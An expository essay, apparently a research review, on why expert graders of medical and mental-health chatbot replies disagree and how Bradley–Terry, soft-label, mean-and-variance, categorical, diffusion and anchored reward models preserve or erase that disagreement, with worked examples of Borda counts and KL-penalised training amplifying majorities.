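The odds ratio compares the odds of a split in each group with the odds in the group without uncertainty. For missing context, the odds are 0.39 (28.0/72.0), compared with 0.15 (13.2/86.8) in the group without uncertainty. A second set of tags gave a similar result, with graders splitting on 35.3 per cent of cases where the message lacked enough context and 25.8 per cent of cases where it had enough.

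This is good evidence that missing information contributes to expert disagreement, and a developer can do something about it with little effort. But missing information may not be the main cause, since the tags explain only 3.4 per cent of the variation in disagreement. A better test would be to add the missing facts to a case and have physicians grade it again, which nobody did. When a message is vague, clinicians also have to decide how to respond without enough information. One might ask the user first, another might answer for the most likely patient, and a third might guard against the worst case. They may well choose between these according to their frameworks, in which case some of the 28 per cent reflects differences of principle that the missing context exposed.

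The result for medical ambiguity, an odds ratio of 1.01, is more surprising, but it is not evidence against frameworks. A message counts as ambiguous in this sense when medicine has no settled answer, and two physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can readily agree that the answer should admit it. Frameworks differ over what a clinician should put first, which the tag does not measure. The result is therefore as compatible with deep conflicts between frameworks as with none.

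### Do experts agree with themselves?

Pathologists have done the repeat test that HealthBench lacks. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016) had pathologists from eight US states read 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. According to a later imaging study, *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92 per cent of the time for invasive cancer, 84 per cent for ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) and 53 per cent for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

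The figure for atypia is close to the 48 per cent concordance that different pathologists reached on such cases in an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things. But if a pathologist contradicts herself nearly as often as her colleagues contradict her, hardly any of the disagreement about atypia reflects stable differences between pathologists. Modelling each pathologist separately for these cases would then be a waste of effort.

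Experts can agree with themselves much more often when they apply a fixed rule. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which pathologists judged whether the level of a tumour protein was above each of two cut-offs. They repeated their own verdict 95.9 per cent of the time at one cut-off and 91.4 per cent at the other. They saw the same 15 samples on consecutive days, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

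Both studies concern what is on a slide. Judging the quality of writing is closer to grading a chatbot, but there is less evidence about it. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and IT scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, then rescored some of the proposals about three months later. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, 25 per cent fell by a point and 37.5 per cent rose by a point.

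Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that expert judgement evolves, so a model trained to match it is being matched to something that keeps changing. Ordinary noise would explain the changes just as well, since the scores moved in both directions. The paper doesn't report how many scores the experts repeated, and all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample could have been as small as eight. Still, if experts commonly change their own scores by a point, a one-point gap between two experts on a single answer means very little. But noise of this kind could not produce a run like psychiatrist C's.

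### Can experts say what their principles are?

Asking experts for their criteria would be an easier way to find their frameworks than repeated grading. To test how much such statements help, Lin and colleagues edited a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to score proposals as a particular expert did. They gave one version only the expert's professional background, and another the background plus the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria reduced accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and made no difference for the other. In the worst case, the rate of exact matches fell from 31.7 to 18.3 per cent.

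Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning that experts apply standards they cannot fully put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. The study does not rule out the more mundane possibility that one small model, altered by one editing technique, couldn't make use of a longer description.

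Lin and colleagues also found that the edited model matched the experts far more often on technical validity (36.4 per cent) than on innovativeness (4.1 per cent). They suggest that judgements are harder to copy when they depend on values or outside knowledge. Market size does not fit this pattern, because it came second at 34.5 per cent even though they had listed it among the qualities that call for outside knowledge and personal judgement.

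Even with these doubts, the experiment is a reason to be careful with interviews like those with the psychiatrists. An expert's account of her framework is a hypothesis about her grades that needs checking against grades she gave to other items. The experiment is also a reason to assign experts to schools by their training rather than their stated criteria.

### Which disagreements survive discussion

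Another approach is to have the experts discuss their disagreements and see which ones remain. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied online crowd workers who classified texts, and found that deliberation can make their answers more accurate. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann and co-authors, 2019) examined experts who assigned stages of sleep to stretches of a medical recording. The study involved 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases, according to the University of Waterloo. The factors it examined affected both whether experts disagreed at first and whether discussion resolved the disagreement, each in its own way. Some of the resulting revisions were large enough to matter for treatment.

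Discussion among experts can correct real mistakes, and a developer who skips it to preserve every view will preserve the mistakes too. But a disagreement can also end because some experts defer to others. One way to check is to have the experts grade similar new cases alone afterwards. If someone gave a good reason in the discussion, the others should now apply it without prompting. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) provides some support for the idea that discussions can supply missing knowledge. In an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists, those who could read specialists' discussions of difficult cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who only saw which of their own labels were wrong.

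Disagreement that persists after a proper discussion is harder to interpret in counselling than in sleep medicine. If two experts still differ about a sleep stage, the recording is probably unclear. If they still differ about a reply to a suicidal user, the user's message may be unclear or the experts may want different things from the reply, and the developer needs the other tests to find out which.

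### When experts do agree

Consensus labels work well in some projects, even in medicine and mental health. The table compares two such cases with the more divided panels. Kappa and alpha are calculated slightly differently, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact differences between their scores.

| What the judges decided | Scale | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good a reply to a troubled user is, on eight criteria | 1 to 5 | 3 psychiatrists | alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |
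| How hard a German exam question is | Easy, medium, hard | 10 physicians | alpha 0.21 |
| Whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion | Met or not | 186 physicians | alpha just under 0.4 (estimate) |
| Whether an answer to a German exam question is correct | Correct or not | The same 10 physicians | alpha 0.60 |
| Whether a reply to a user with psychosis does any of seven things | Yes or no | 2 lay raters | kappa 0.80 |

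The two German rows come from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Physicians judged whether AI models had correctly filled a gap in a medical statement, and how difficult the question was. Without calibration or discussion, they agreed fairly well about correctness but poorly about difficulty on the same 200 questions. Since the same physicians made both judgements, the explanation must lie in what the researchers asked. The physicians rated difficulty from their own impression alone, but for correctness they had a reference answer on the screen, guidelines with examples, and the option to abstain, which they used more on harder questions.

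Philipp and colleagues also report that 2.0 per cent of the 19,000 answers ended without a consensus. This low figure mostly reflects the grading method rather than near-unanimity among the physicians. For most questions, two physicians graded each answer, and a third voted if they had not reached a majority. A third vote on a yes-or-no question always breaks a tie unless somebody abstains. Before that vote, 2,770 of 18,000 answers, about 15 per cent, had no majority.

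The German panel and HealthBench's physicians both used a yes-or-no scale, but the German panel agreed much more, so the scale does not explain the difference. The likelier reason is that a gap in an exam question has an answer that a physician can look up, while a HealthBench criterion often calls for a judgement about what the response should have done. Detailed written criteria are not enough by themselves to produce agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 in which clinicians used structured criteria and reached a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression, though they did far better on some other diagnoses.

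Some high agreement coefficients in this field compare language models with human experts. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95 between language-model judges and human experts for the guidance and information in counselling replies. These ICCs, calculated after averaging each chatbot's scores over 1,000 conversations, show that the two kinds of judge rank chatbots similarly, but they do not measure whether clinicians agree with each other about a reply.

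The psychosis study had the highest agreement in the table, on a subject that had strongly divided the psychiatrists. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and wrote seven yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's reply, such as whether it fails to suggest professional help or validates the user's delusion. They tried the questions on three sample messages and reworded any that had poor agreement between raters. Two people then each answered all seven questions for 64 replies, reaching the kappa of 0.80.

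Neither of the two had clinical training, so the result suggests that careful wording can make a clinical question answerable by a layperson, not that experts converged. Whether a reply suggests professional help is a plain matter of fact, much like whether it says it comes from an AI. The vaguer questions probably remained harder. When Reese and colleagues tested language models on the same task, a panel of three matched the human labels almost perfectly on referral (kappa 0.97) but poorly on whether a reply embellishes the delusion (0.34).

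The questions given to the raters already reflect disputed clinical choices. Reese and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if it challenges a delusion, gives any advice other than a referral or encourages the user to go on talking. A psychiatrist who prioritises engagement, like Rater B, might well object to the last two rules. The first differs from guidelines for clinicians, which, as Reese and colleagues note, recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate such beliefs. It may be right to forbid a chatbot to do what a therapist should do, but that is a decision about good practice, and the researchers and their five clinical advisers made it before the two raters began. The kappa of 0.80 shows that the raters understood the rules in the same way, but other psychiatrists could apply them just as consistently and still think them wrong.

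## What does an ordinary reward model do with divided labels?

A developer who skips the tests for noise, missing information and framework can pool every expert's comparisons and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. Every answer gets a score, but the fitting procedure does not show that the experts were divided. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score means.

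They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model. This includes which expert made the comparison, what she imagined about the user, the criterion she used and her lapses of attention. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so most comparisons go against answers that mention it. The reward model cannot learn from these comparisons that the few who wanted the information needed it badly.

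### Pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof starts from the condition that the best-fitting scores must satisfy. For every answer a,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

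The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets every other answer once, and the right side is the number it wins in the data. Suppose a wins more often than b in the data, but the model scores a no higher than b. The model then predicts that a does no better than b against any opponent, so it predicts no more wins for a than for b. This contradicts the condition, so a must have the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the condition to the mathematician Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

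The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a real reward model computes every score with the same network and cannot adjust one without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under such a restriction, a model can even score one answer below another when every judge preferred it. The Borda result therefore describes the method's target, and a real model may do worse.

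The Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote when there are only two answers, but it can depart from the majority when there are three, as an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. The first three rows of the table give the value each group of experts places on three answers.

| | Reply X | Reply Y | Reply Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of experts | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of experts | 0 | 3 | 2 |
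| 10% of experts | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Reply X has the highest average value, and 60 per cent of the experts prefer it to each of the others. Yet the reward model gives Y the highest score because 90 per cent prefer it to Z. Solving the fitted model's equations for this case gives X only a 46 per cent chance of beating Y, although 60 per cent of the experts chose X over Y.

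If the developer had never included Z, X would have come first. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies are in the sample, and adding a few paraphrases of Z would strengthen the effect. The ranking also depends on how the developer prepares the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, taking the majority vote on each pair before fitting replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. X wins both of its contests, so majority labels would put X first, whereas raw labels put Y first. A developer who takes majority votes to clean the data is therefore also changing the voting rule, and could instead choose the rule deliberately.

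The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, the experts who favour X can make X win by falsely claiming that Z is better than Y, which lowers Y's count without changing X's. Slightly more than a tenth of the panel, or about one in six of X's supporters, would be enough.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can have an incentive to behave this way, but not that they do. To act on it, an expert would need some idea of how her colleagues vote. Her vote hardly affects the result in a large anonymous pool, but it matters a great deal on a panel of three, whose members may know each other's views well. Going back to averaged ratings would not remove the incentive, since an expert can pull an average towards her own view by giving a 1 when she thinks the right rating is a 2.

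### How strongly experts feel is lost

The second problem already arises with two answers. Suppose that 60 per cent of experts slightly prefer answer A, which they value at 1 against 0 for answer B. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer B, which they value at 10 against 0 for A. The average value of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If each expert consistently picks the answer she prefers, 60 per cent of comparisons go to A, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of

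$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

in favour of A. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would not change the fitted gap, because the experts would make the same choices.

A better way of fitting the scores can't solve this in general either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In both, everyone values one answer at 0. In the first, half the people value the other answer at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50/50 when comparing the two answers, however much data the developer collects, so any method must rank the answers the same way for both populations and be wrong about one of them.

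The fitted scores rank answers by average value if hidden context shifts each answer's value independently and with the same spread. This assumption reasonably describes tired or careless judges, but it fits contested items badly because some replies divide experts far more than others.

The example also depends on the experts being consistent. If each expert chose with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, those who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would almost always pick B. A would then get 44 per cent of the choices and B would rightly win. People waver more when they care less, so inconsistent choices give some information about strength of preference, but not enough to recover the average reliably. Halpern and colleagues report that the worst-case loss of average value grows at least in proportion to how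 sharply judges' choices follow their preferences. This is a problem for expert panels, because developers usually want experts to be consistent.

A unanimous panel can produce the same file as a divided one. If every expert finds A marginally better, but the replies are so close that each picks A only 60 per cent of the time, the fitted gap is again 0.41. That gap fairly summarises what the unanimous panel thinks, and choosing A does no harm there, whereas in the divided panel it overrides a large minority who feel strongly.

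The repeat test for noise would separate the two cases, since members of the wavering panel would repeat their choice only 52 per cent of the time and members of the divided panel nearly always. A developer with only a pool of anonymous single comparisons cannot tell the two apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers rather than choices between two. That seems too strong where the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, since Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per annotator are enough. Those models make assumptions about how preferences are structured, and a developer would have to check whether they hold for clinicians.

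### What cancels along with leniency

Ignoring the strength of preferences also has a benefit. When a clinician compares two replies herself, neither her leniency nor how much of the rating scale she uses affects the result. If she rates replies from 1 to 5 and a colleague with the same opinions rates them only between 3 and 4, they would still make the same comparisons. Poor agreement on ratings therefore need not mean poor agreement on preferences. The three psychiatrists might have agreed considerably better if the researchers had asked them to compare answers, but they rated answers one at a time, so this remains a guess.

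Cancelling the offsets does not guarantee good agreement. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of answers to everyday requests, three to five annotators rated both answers in a pair from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the difference between each annotator's two ratings as that person's preference. This removes every constant offset, yet agreement on preferences was still only 0.39 on a weighted kappa.

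Some of what cancels out is also worth keeping. Psychiatrist C, for example, gave near-uniform 2s on boundaries to answers that did not say they came from an AI. C's scores would tie in about 85 per cent of pairs drawn at random from the study's answers, so a reward model trained on comparisons would learn next to nothing from C on this criterion and would follow the other two psychiatrists instead. C's objection applied to nearly every answer, and a judge who can only say which of two answers is better cannot report that both fall short.

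### How training enlarges a small majority

A gap of 0.41 looks like a modest lead, but its effect depends on the training step that follows. Developers usually have the language model maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of the answers are from the old ones. The best solution has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

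$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, and π(y) is its probability after training. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds of A become e<sup>0.405/0.1</sup> ≈ 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other penalty weights and for a nearly even split.

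| Penalty weight β | A's share after a 60/40 split | A's share after a 51/49 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The experts' split survives only in the first row. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse and stress that it does not require a faulty reward model. Even when the reward model has learned the 51/49 split perfectly, training with no penalty at all produces an assistant that always gives the majority's answer. They also cite earlier work in which language models often put over 99 per cent of their probability on the dominant opinion, although the formula alone does not prove that training caused this.

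Setting β to 1 matches the experts' split only because the two answers started out equally likely. If the original model gave A 10 per cent of the time, the trained model would give it 14 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of the experts chose it. The penalty thus preserves tendencies of the original model that no expert has approved. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing it with a term that rewards variety, so that the best solution reproduces the reward model's proportions whatever the starting point. In tests on two small language models, this brought the answers 29 and 41 per cent closer to those proportions on their own measure. For the divided panel, it would preserve the 60/40 split by giving B to 40 per cent of users, more or less at random, but it would not restore the information that B's supporters felt ten times as strongly.

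A developer can also use a reward model without further training the language model, by having it write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues find that this method also amplifies whatever the reward favours. In the two-answer example, the size of the gap no longer matters. If A and B are equally likely, six attempts include at least one A 98 per cent of the time, and the user then gets A whether the experts split 60/40 or 51/49.

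These figures describe an ideal optimum with only two possible answers. Real training stops earlier and handles many phrasings, so the result would probably differ from 98 per cent. The amplification can also be useful. If the 40 per cent had misread the message, the developer would want their answer to disappear. The problem is that training enlarges the majority's lead in the same way whatever caused the split.

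### Do real reward models notice contested pairs?

In theory, a reward model fitted to every individual label should at least give the two answers in a closely divided pair similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do this. They used HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They recovered the individual annotations, including those for HelpSteer2 pairs that the public version leaves out because of high disagreement. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged.

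To find out why, they read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
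| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They assigned causes only to pairs that annotators disagreed on, and pairs that everyone agreed on may differ in length and format just as often. They also inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators or having them judge the same pair again. If an annotator chose carelessly between a long answer and a short one, the resulting disagreement would therefore be attributed to length. Neither dataset covers professional practice, and a panel of clinicians would probably disagree about things other than formatting.

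The results for reward models do not depend on the causes. Zhang and colleagues trained several models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, produced these average gaps between its preferred answer and the other:

| Type of pair | Average gap in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
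| Annotators divided | 1.22 |
| Annotators divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps for divided pairs as similar to those for agreed ones. In these figures, they fall about halfway between the gaps for ties and those for agreed pairs. Still, it is striking that the gap is larger when people on both sides feel strongly.

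They then found that a small gap cannot serve as a warning that annotators are divided. All the single-score models, including two large published reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did slightly worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49. One likely reason is that a gap can be small either because annotators find the answers equally good or because they are deadlocked, and a single score for each answer can't distinguish the two.

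Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference to this test. On MultiPref, it lowered the Bradley–Terry model's confidence in pairs that everyone agreed on from 0.79 to 0.67, but its AUC only moved from 0.46 to 0.44. Keeping all the labels is therefore not enough for a developer with divided experts if the model still gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan's group and Zhang's both went on to build reward models that output a range of scores.

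Automated evaluation can have the same weakness. Many developers use a language model to judge assistants against each other, and Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of divided MultiPref pairs, compared with 73 per cent of agreed ones. In a public benchmark, they also found six vague requests where one assistant asked for clarification, and the judge marked that assistant down in five. Six cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an assistant that asks before advising, as a clinician would, could lose points even where experts are divided about whether to ask.

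### When the losing answer was acceptable too

In a comparison, the judge must pick a winner even if she would be content with either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed this constraint in *Hidden Consensus*. They had 20 Malaysian members of the public judge AI answers to 107 locally sensitive questions, such as how to show solidarity with Gaza at work. Each question had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not.

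For 79 per cent of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. In these cases, a procedure that keeps one winner would discard an answer with majority support. For 41 per cent, no answer had a clear lead, so the winner depended on the tie-breaking rule. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can create the consensus that reward modelling assumes.

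They attribute the pattern to Malaysia's different cultural and historical perspectives, but the 79 per cent does not show this. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had ticked answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they chose deliberately, but do not measure how often perspectives clashed. Chua and colleagues also report that keeping one winner made the answers labelled A look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, although B received the most approvals. Because 44 questions were tied, that ranking may largely result from the tie-breaking rule.

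The study trained no reward model and involved no experts, but its way of asking questions would be useful with clinicians. In the 60/40 example, a model that nearly always gives A does little harm if B's supporters would also accept A. If they consider A dangerous, they have a serious objection that the same comparisons don't record. Asking each expert which answers she would accept, as well as which she prefers, would distinguish these cases with little extra effort.

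## How can a reward model predict a spread of expert scores?

To make a reward model reflect disagreement among experts, a developer can change the training target, the form of the model's output, or both. A distributional reward model changes the output by giving a probability for each of a range of scores instead of a single score for an answer. Methods differ in how much disagreement they can represent, from a single vote share to a distribution with two separate peaks.

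### Soft labels

The smallest change is to keep the ordinary reward model and train it on the vote share. If three of five clinicians prefer reply 1, the target for that pair is 0.6 instead of 1. Researchers call this a soft label. Suppose that m experts judge a pair, k of them choose reply 1, and the model gives reply 1 a winning probability of p. Adding up the usual penalty over the individual votes gives

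$$-k\ln p-(m-k)\ln(1-p)=m\left[-\frac{k}{m}\ln p-\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the penalty for the soft label k/m. Training on soft labels is therefore the same as training on every vote, except that separate votes give more weight to pairs with larger panels. Both penalties are lowest when p equals k/m. For a three-to-two vote, this means a score gap of 0.41. With a majority label, the penalty keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the target sets no limit on the gap.

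Soft labels keep information that majority labels discard, and in experiments they improve reward models' probabilities, but there is little evidence that they improve the models' choice of winner. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote, accuracy was slightly lower than with majority labels, at 64.8 against 66.3 per cent on MultiPref and 67.8 against 68.3 per cent on HelpSteer2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on RewardBench, which counts one answer in each pair as right. Soft labels gave lower accuracy than majority labels after training on MultiPref (71.7 against 75.9 per cent), but higher accuracy after training on HelpSteer3-Preference (79.4 against 77.7 per cent).

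Fang and colleagues judged the probabilities by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice (1 or 0). If experts split 60/40, a prediction of 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.24, and an overconfident 98 per cent scores 0.38. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of choices that real people made between answers, the MultiPref model scored 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. The majority-label score is worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50 per cent. Soft labels don't always beat that baseline either, since the model trained with them on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 0.267. Fang and colleagues also discarded every training pair that split exactly evenly, so the comparison leaves out the most contested items.

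However accurate its probabilities are, a model that gives each answer one score cannot distinguish between experts who agree that two answers are equally good and experts who are evenly split over which is better. It needs more outputs to represent that difference.

### A mean and a spread for each answer

The mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each answer a bell curve of values with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a random judge prefers answer a to answer b is then

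$$P(a \succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call the usual penalty, applied to this probability, a probit loss. A wide spread brings the probability closer to 50 per cent without bringing the means together.

Comparisons can reveal a spread even though no judge reports one. Suppose that a divisive reply beats a weak reply 69 per cent of the time and loses to a strong reply 69 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a single score, can fit these two results only if the strong reply beats the weak one 83 per cent of the time. If the experts choose the strong reply over the weak one almost every time, the model cannot fit all three results. The mean-and-variance model can, for example with means of 1, 3 and 5 for the weak, divisive and strong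 replies, and standard deviations of 0.5, 4 and 0.5.

This kind of inference needs replies that have each been compared with several others. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref include only two replies in each comparison task, so a model has to make up for the missing comparisons by using data on similar replies to other questions.

The formula also assumes that an expert's opinion of one reply is independent of her opinion of the other. In the earlier panel, 60 per cent of experts value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. A model with both distributions exactly right that drew the two values independently would predict that A wins 48 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The experts choose A 60 per cent of the time, so the model can match their votes only by getting at least one distribution wrong. Zhang and colleagues add a correlation between the two values, which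 they estimate from the share of annotators who call the pair a tie. This correlation can represent experts who rate similar replies alike, but it is never negative, so it cannot represent two camps with opposite preferences.

Another limitation is that a bell curve has only one peak. If half the psychiatrists score an answer 2 and the other half score it 4, the best-fitting curve peaks at 3, even though nobody gave that score.

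### Two separate peaks

The categorical model, also from Siththaranjan and colleagues, avoids the bell curve by listing n evenly spaced values, u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>n</sub>, and giving each a probability. If an expert prefers a to b, the penalty is

$$-\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p(u_i\mid a)\,p(u_j\mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where w<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if u<sub>i</sub> is the higher value, 0 if it is the lower and ½ if they are equal. The double sum is the chance that a value drawn for a beats one drawn for b. This model can put half its probability on 2 and half on 4.

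But the penalty depends only on which value is higher, so the model cannot learn from comparisons how far apart the values should be. Changing the list from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 would leave every penalty the same. If experts have rated the replies on a rubric, the developer can avoid this problem by training the model on the distribution of their scores. Zhang and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicts what share of annotators will give each score from 1 to 5.

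The newest method borrows from image generation. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, published a model that produces scores by removing noise. (This is a different group from the one behind HelpSteer3-Preference.) In training, they mix a real rating r<sub>0</sub> with random noise ε:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

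The factor ᾱ<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the rating remains at noise level t. A small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating, the noise level and a language model's numerical summary of the question and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes its predicted noise in ten steps, which leaves one plausible rating. The default is to repeat this 32 times and collect the results in a histogram. If similar answers received 2s and 4s in training, some runs should end near 2 and others near 4, with few near 3.

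The extra network has only 12 million parameters, compared with the language model's 7.5 billion, and the 32 runs happen in parallel. Scoring an answer takes 1.63 times as long as with the ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues started from.

They argue that earlier distributional models cannot represent several peaks because each assumes a particular family of distributions. This is true of the bell curve but not of the categorical model, since five categories can represent any distribution of ratings on a five-point rubric. The diffusion model has a clearer advantage when scores are finer or when several criteria matter together. It samples scores for 19 attributes jointly, so it could in principle show whether the experts who found a reply unsafe also found it empathetic.

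A second version of the diffusion model trains on comparisons, which come without real ratings. Wang and colleagues give every winning reply the same artificial positive score and every losing reply the same negative score. For a reply that wins about half its comparisons, the model will then tend to predict two peaks, whether some experts love it and others hate it or they all find it average.

### Anchors for the scale

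In the mean-and-variance model, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{2\mu_a-2\mu_b}{\sqrt{(2\sigma_a)^2+(2\sigma_b)^2}}=\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

Adding a constant to every mean also changes nothing. Fang and colleagues point out that no number of comparisons can therefore determine the size of the spreads. A predicted standard deviation of 1 might mean half a point on the rubric or two points, so a developer cannot sensibly use a rule such as "send every reply with a spread above 1 to a clinician".

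Doubling does not change how a single model ranks replies, even under a cautious rule such as the mean minus one standard deviation, because it doubles that score for every reply. But Fang and colleagues also found that their trained model's predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information. Doubling alone would not cause this correlation. A more likely reason is that each reply is compared with too few others for the model to tell a wide spread from a small difference in means.

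Their remedy is to add anchor labels, which record whether a reply is better than a low threshold τ<sub>1</sub> and whether it is better than a high threshold τ<sub>2</sub>. If z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are the points where Φ equals the shares of judges who place the reply above each threshold, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

The table applies these formulas to four invented replies, with thresholds of 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point rubric.

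| Experts above 2.5 | Experts above 3.5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 84% | 50% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 3.0 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 50% | no solution | no solution |

The first and third replies have the same mean, but the anchors show that experts nearly agree on one and disagree widely on the other. The last row is the panel that gives half 2s and half 4s. No scores fall between the thresholds, so z<sub>1</sub> equals z<sub>2</sub> and the formula divides by zero. The proof that two anchors are enough assumes a bell curve, which rules this case out. On a real panel of this kind, a trained model would probably predict a very large spread. This would be a useful warning that the experts disagree, but it would not show that they form two camps.

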